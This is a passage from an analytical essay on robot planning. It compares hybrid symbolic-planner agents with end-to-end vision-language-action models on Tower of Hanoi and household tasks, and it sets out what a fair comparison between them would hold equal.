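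Kaelbling's warning fits π0 well, since its success rate fell from 34% to zero when one block was added. But Rus had already granted that models are powerful where people can describe a task from first principles, and gave folding laundry as a task where they cannot. The Tower of Hanoi has one rule about sizes, and the household simulators apply fixed effects to every action. A symbolic planner should be expected to win under these conditions, so its better results there do not count against Rus's claim about laundry.

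Some researchers expect a single model to make the separate parts unnecessary. Woods (2026), in *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, reports that Vincent Sitzmann of MIT expects world models to do for embodied intelligence what language models did for text. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that this will not happen soon. A version of V-JEPA 2 that predicts the results of a robot's actions made no progress on even a single Hanoi move. It completed 94% of the single-move task on average when people supplied six pictures of intermediate stages, such as grasping and lifting, so it could reach nearby targets but could not choose them itself.

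### What a fair comparison would hold equal

To find out what a planner contributes, researchers would have to change the planner and keep everything else the same. Neither of the two main studies does this between its hybrid and its end-to-end agents:

| | Hanoi study | Household study |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the rules | Only the hybrid received a graph of feasible moves | Only the hybrid used rules in PDDL |
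| Perception | Only the hybrid had a separate detector | Only the hybrid had a program to guide its exploration |
| Movement | Different controllers | The same, supplied by the simulator |
| Underlying model | Small networks against π0 | The same Qwen models, but Gemini only acted directly |

Some of the missing tests would be easy to run. In the Hanoi study, the hybrid's controllers could follow GPT-5's plans, and π0 could receive the detector's estimates of the blocks' positions. In the household study, Gemini could run inside the hybrid, and the direct agents could receive the action rules in words. Comparison with a classical planner that uses the same facts would show how much the language model adds.

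The comparison should also include human effort. Fifty demonstrations are fewer than 300, but the count leaves out the time people spent labelling transitions and matching photographs. For end-to-end agents, the comparison should include pretraining. The fairest way to count it depends on how many tasks the robot will learn, since a household robot can use the same pretraining for hundreds of chores, while a machine that only stacks blocks uses it for a single task.

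The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Every puzzle and chore in these studies can be described with the hybrid's symbols. A harder test would include surprises, such as a block stuck to the one below it. The hybrid would have no predicate for "stuck" and might plan the same move again, while a VLA might never have been trained to pull blocks apart. Researchers should also report success on both single steps and whole tasks, because otherwise poor grasping can be mistaken for poor planning.
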